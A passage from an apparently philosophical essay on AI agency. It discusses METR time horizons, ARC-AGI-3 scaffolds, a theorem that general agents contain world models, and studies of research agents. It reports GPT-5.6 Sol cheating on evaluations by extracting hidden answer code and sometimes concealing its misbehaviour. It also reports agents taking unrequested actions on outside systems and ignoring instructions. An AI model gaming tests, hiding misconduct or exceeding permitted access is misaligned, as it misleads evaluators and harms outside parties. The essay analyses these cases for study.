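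This makes it hard to classify a transformer in use. Its weights don't change, so it belongs in Class II if we treat the text it has read and written as memory. But if we treat that text as part of the rule, each output changes how the model handles the next input, which puts it in Class III. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But their condition seems to depend on where the observer draws the line between memory and rule.

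On the more generous reading, a model could meet the condition by imitation after all. A chatbot might write that it has learned to distrust a certain website and then discount information from it for the rest of the conversation. Its own output would have changed how it treats later input, even if it wrote the sentence only because people often write such things. Meeting the condition would not make the chatbot an agent, just as it does not make the memristor one.

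## What success at long and unfamiliar tasks shows

Most of the experiments on goal pursuit used small grids, block towers and simulated portfolios. AI agents can now also do jobs that take skilled people a day or more, and play games without being told the rules. Success at such tasks is direct evidence that their agency is human-level in performance. It may also be evidence about what kind of agency they have, since a fixed routine is unlikely to keep working through hundreds of steps and many surprises.

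### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of the length of tasks an AI system can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Task length is defined as the time a skilled person needs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

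METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

logit P(success) = *β* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the probability is 50%. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6, the curve predicts a success rate of 77% on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

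Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt and about a third on none. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

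METR's measure is somewhat related to an agent's ability to keep an intention. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To succeed, an agent has to use what it learned earlier in the task.

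But a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not agency. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, and gives the example of a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. The mouse's time horizon would be zero because METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, yet the mouse is an agent and pursues its goal for longer than most coding agents do.

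### Three horizons for one model

In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours". It gave only a lower bound because it had few tasks that take people that long, so a handful of results could change the estimate a lot. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Cheating caused a different problem the following month, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer to one task. Sol's estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

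| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. When it excluded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

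The spread shows how much measured success depends on the goal we attribute to the system, which was part of Rajcic and Søgaard's point about goal-directedness. If Sol's goal was to solve the problem under the rules, it failed whenever it cheated, but if its goal was to get the highest score, it did very well, like Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt and sucks it up again. Finding a way around a test takes some understanding of how it works, so the cheating is hardly evidence that Sol pursued no goal.

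The cheating is less clear as evidence about norms. A human contractor who copied the answer key would usually know that he was breaking a rule. METR says that cheating rates can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task, so some of Sol's attempts may have come from instructions that left the rule unclear. METR also says that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. The concealment is better evidence that the model represented the rule, because hiding something has little point unless someone would object to it. But a model could also learn to omit things from its reports because training penalised it for mentioning them.

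### Games without instructions

METR tells an agent what to do, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games in which the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The score depends on how far the player gets and how few actions it needs, so a player that tries everything at random does badly.

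People can solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. With the second scaffold, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. They came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

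Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for the state of each game and its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for solving the maze, for combat, for the patrols' movements, and for checking its predictions against what happened. Arghal and colleagues had found GPT-5.1-Thinking walking toward dead ends it had already discovered. Astra seems to have largely overcome that weakness, at least in games like these.

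Imitation explains this result less well than it explains most others. A model could have seen many mazes and block puzzles in training, but it still had to experiment to work out which rules applied. Copying the moves people usually make would waste actions whenever a game departed from the familiar pattern. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra can form beliefs about an unfamiliar environment and use them to plan.

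Working out a goal is different from having a goal of one's own. Astra inferred the designers' winning condition and pursued it because its task was to play. The human participants were also pursuing someone else's goal, and ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they completed. But a participant could have decided that a dull game wasn't worth playing for $5. The benchmark doesn't measure such decisions, since a player who gave up for a good reason would get a low score. ARC Prize says that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

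### Which score belongs to the model?

The scaffolds differ in what they retain as the model plays. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives the model the information needed to play and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort.

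| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the bottom row. Astra did far better in the adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Switching reasoning off presumably left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

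But the headline goes too far, because nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains any information about the games. The adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out. The people in ARC Prize's tests also remembered their earlier moves, and they would probably have done much worse if they had lost their memory after every move and had to rely on notes. So 99.9% is the more relevant score for judging whether the system plays these games as well as people do. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, because it came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

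Neither score belongs to the model alone, since a model can't make a move without a scaffold. We can still ask how much each contributes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled Sol's scores. Three times 7.8% is still less than 25%, so unless OpenAI started from a much higher score on other games, Astra accounts for much of the difference. Strands Agents, however, reports that its own scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its product and deserves less weight, but if it is right, good memory and tools can close most of the gap for a weaker model too.

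Astra wrote its maze-solver itself, which is more like a person making a tool than being handed the answer. If engineers had built a maze-solving program into the scaffold, we should credit the scaffold, not Astra, for solving the maze.

### A competent agent contains a model of its world

Astra's notes describe how its games work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain information about how its environment works, even if it writes none of it down.

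They considered an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent can see the whole state, and can get from any state to any other. A *world model* is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which are the chances of ending up in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. A goal of depth *n* requires the agent to achieve up to *n* sub-goals in order, and may offer alternative ways to succeed. The agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who knows how such an agent would act for each goal can compute estimates *P̂* that satisfy

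|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is at most 10%, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.11 of the truth for goals of depth 51, and within about 0.03 for goals of depth 501.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time, though we don't know this. We tell it either to press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than *k* times. It succeeds if it does either. When *k* is 50, a competent robot presses blue, and when *k* is 90, it presses red. A nearly perfect robot switches from blue to red when *k* is about 70, so we can infer how often the door opens. We infer this from the robot's choices of button alone, so whatever determines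 those choices must contain the information.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions needs no world model, even if it always acts optimally. This fits the thermostat, which can switch the heating correctly without containing any information about how quickly the room warms.

The theorem's assumptions are too strict for real environments, but the result seems fairly robust. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. This makes the theorem more relevant to language models, which usually sample their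 tokens and see only part of the systems they work on. For agents that act at random, the extension requires *δ* to be below one half.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

The theorem implies that a system able to achieve a wide range of long goals in an environment would have to contain information about how that environment responds to its actions. This makes it harder to hold the sceptical view that such a system contains only information about which words tend to follow which.

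Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. An enormous table that listed the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, since we could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. Functionalists can deny that this table has beliefs, just as they can for a table of answers to questions. We also need evidence about how a system produces its actions. The program Astra wrote to check its predictions supplies some, because in it we can see a model of the game being used.

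A world model also isn't enough for agency. A weather simulation contains a good model of the atmosphere, but it doesn't act. The theorem assumes an agent that is given a goal and pursues it competently, so it doesn't show whether the agent could question the goal or has any stake in achieving it.

It is also unclear whether any current system meets the condition. The theorem requires a bound on failure across a wide range of goals in one environment, but an agent that completes half of METR's software tasks of a certain length has shown competence only at those tasks. Agents that play small, closed games are the most likely to meet the condition.

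### How much help agents get

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the agent does them without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined what the company's researchers had used coding agents for. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

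Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from data published by OpenAI and Google that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate how long a task agents can manage in real research. Naam also argues that the gap between forecasts and practice is growing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, the company's researchers said their work advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would change soon.

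These findings are a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to work unsupervised for two days, but they are weaker evidence against agency. Managers also interrupt new employees, sometimes to correct a mistake and sometimes because they have changed their minds or forgotten to mention something. OpenAI's count doesn't separate these cases. If people mostly supplied missing information, the agents lacked context, but if people mostly had to remind the agents of their goal, that would suggest that the agents could not keep an intention without help.

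### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked more closely at where agents go wrong. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One paper was about the characters that language models can play. The other was supposed to develop a way to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for.

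Both agents did the engineering without help, surveying the literature, repairing faults in their computing environment and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the problems lay in what the agents did next. The agent working on characters had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents asked other AI programs to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the human reviewers' later objections. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

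Nearly everyone would fail to write a good research paper in six days, so failing at it is no reason to deny that something is an agent. How the agents failed does matter. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agents didn't seem to use all of their ability in pursuing the goal, since they had money left, knew that their papers fell short, and could have started fresh copies of themselves on the problem. They also increasingly ignored explicit instructions as the runs went on, including length limits, which looks like poor control of attention. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents lost track of instructions when the scaffold compressed their history, so this failure may be partly caused by the system's memory.

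The agent with the detection problem tests Cohen and Levesque's account of commitment. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it gave up on building a detector and set out to argue that no such detector could exist. Their definition of a persistent goal allows this, because an agent may drop a goal that it believes to be impossible. By that definition, the agent was committed but judged badly. One reviewer called its inference from a few failed attempts "a huge leap". This suggests that human-level commitment takes more than the definition requires. A committed researcher is slow to conclude that her goal is impossible, and looks for better evidence before she gives it up.

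Kirgis and colleagues disclose several reasons for caution. They studied only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also required each agent to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the agent working on the detection problem to write up a negative result. When they repeated that project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, most of the same failures recurred. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent all $3,000 in just over two days.

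Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, covers the abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models still did worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Reinforcement learning may explain much of this pattern, since it works best where a program can check the answer. If so, the weakness comes from how developers train the models and not from the transformer, and it may shrink as they find ways to reward good judgement.

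### Actions nobody asked for

During tests in 2026, AI agents also took unrequested actions on outside systems, including in the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI mentions in its September account. Such actions are not necessarily a sign of agency, because an action that users did not intend can still serve the task someone set. For example, a company might tell a contractor to get a document by Friday, whatever it takes, and he might break into an office to get it. He would have chosen the burglary himself, but in pursuit of a goal the company gave him.

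Poor specification and agency can therefore both explain the same incident. A badly worded task can explain why an unwanted action would help, while the agent's ability to plan explains how it found the action and carried it out. Such incidents are evidence of goal-directed behaviour in roughly the same way as Sol's cheating. They would be evidence of the agent having its own goals only if the actions served no plausible reading of the task, or if the agent kept pursuing the same end across tasks that gave it no reason to.

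Researchers could find out how much the specification matters by repeating a test in a closed simulation and telling the agent explicitly that outside systems are off limits. If the agent then stayed within the limits, the original task was probably unclear. If it acknowledged the limit and went around it anyway, unclear wording would no longer be a good explanation. That still wouldn't show that the agent had weighed the rule against its goal, as the hungry man in the sandwich shop might, because training could have made it pursue a high score so habitually that the rule didn't affect what it did.
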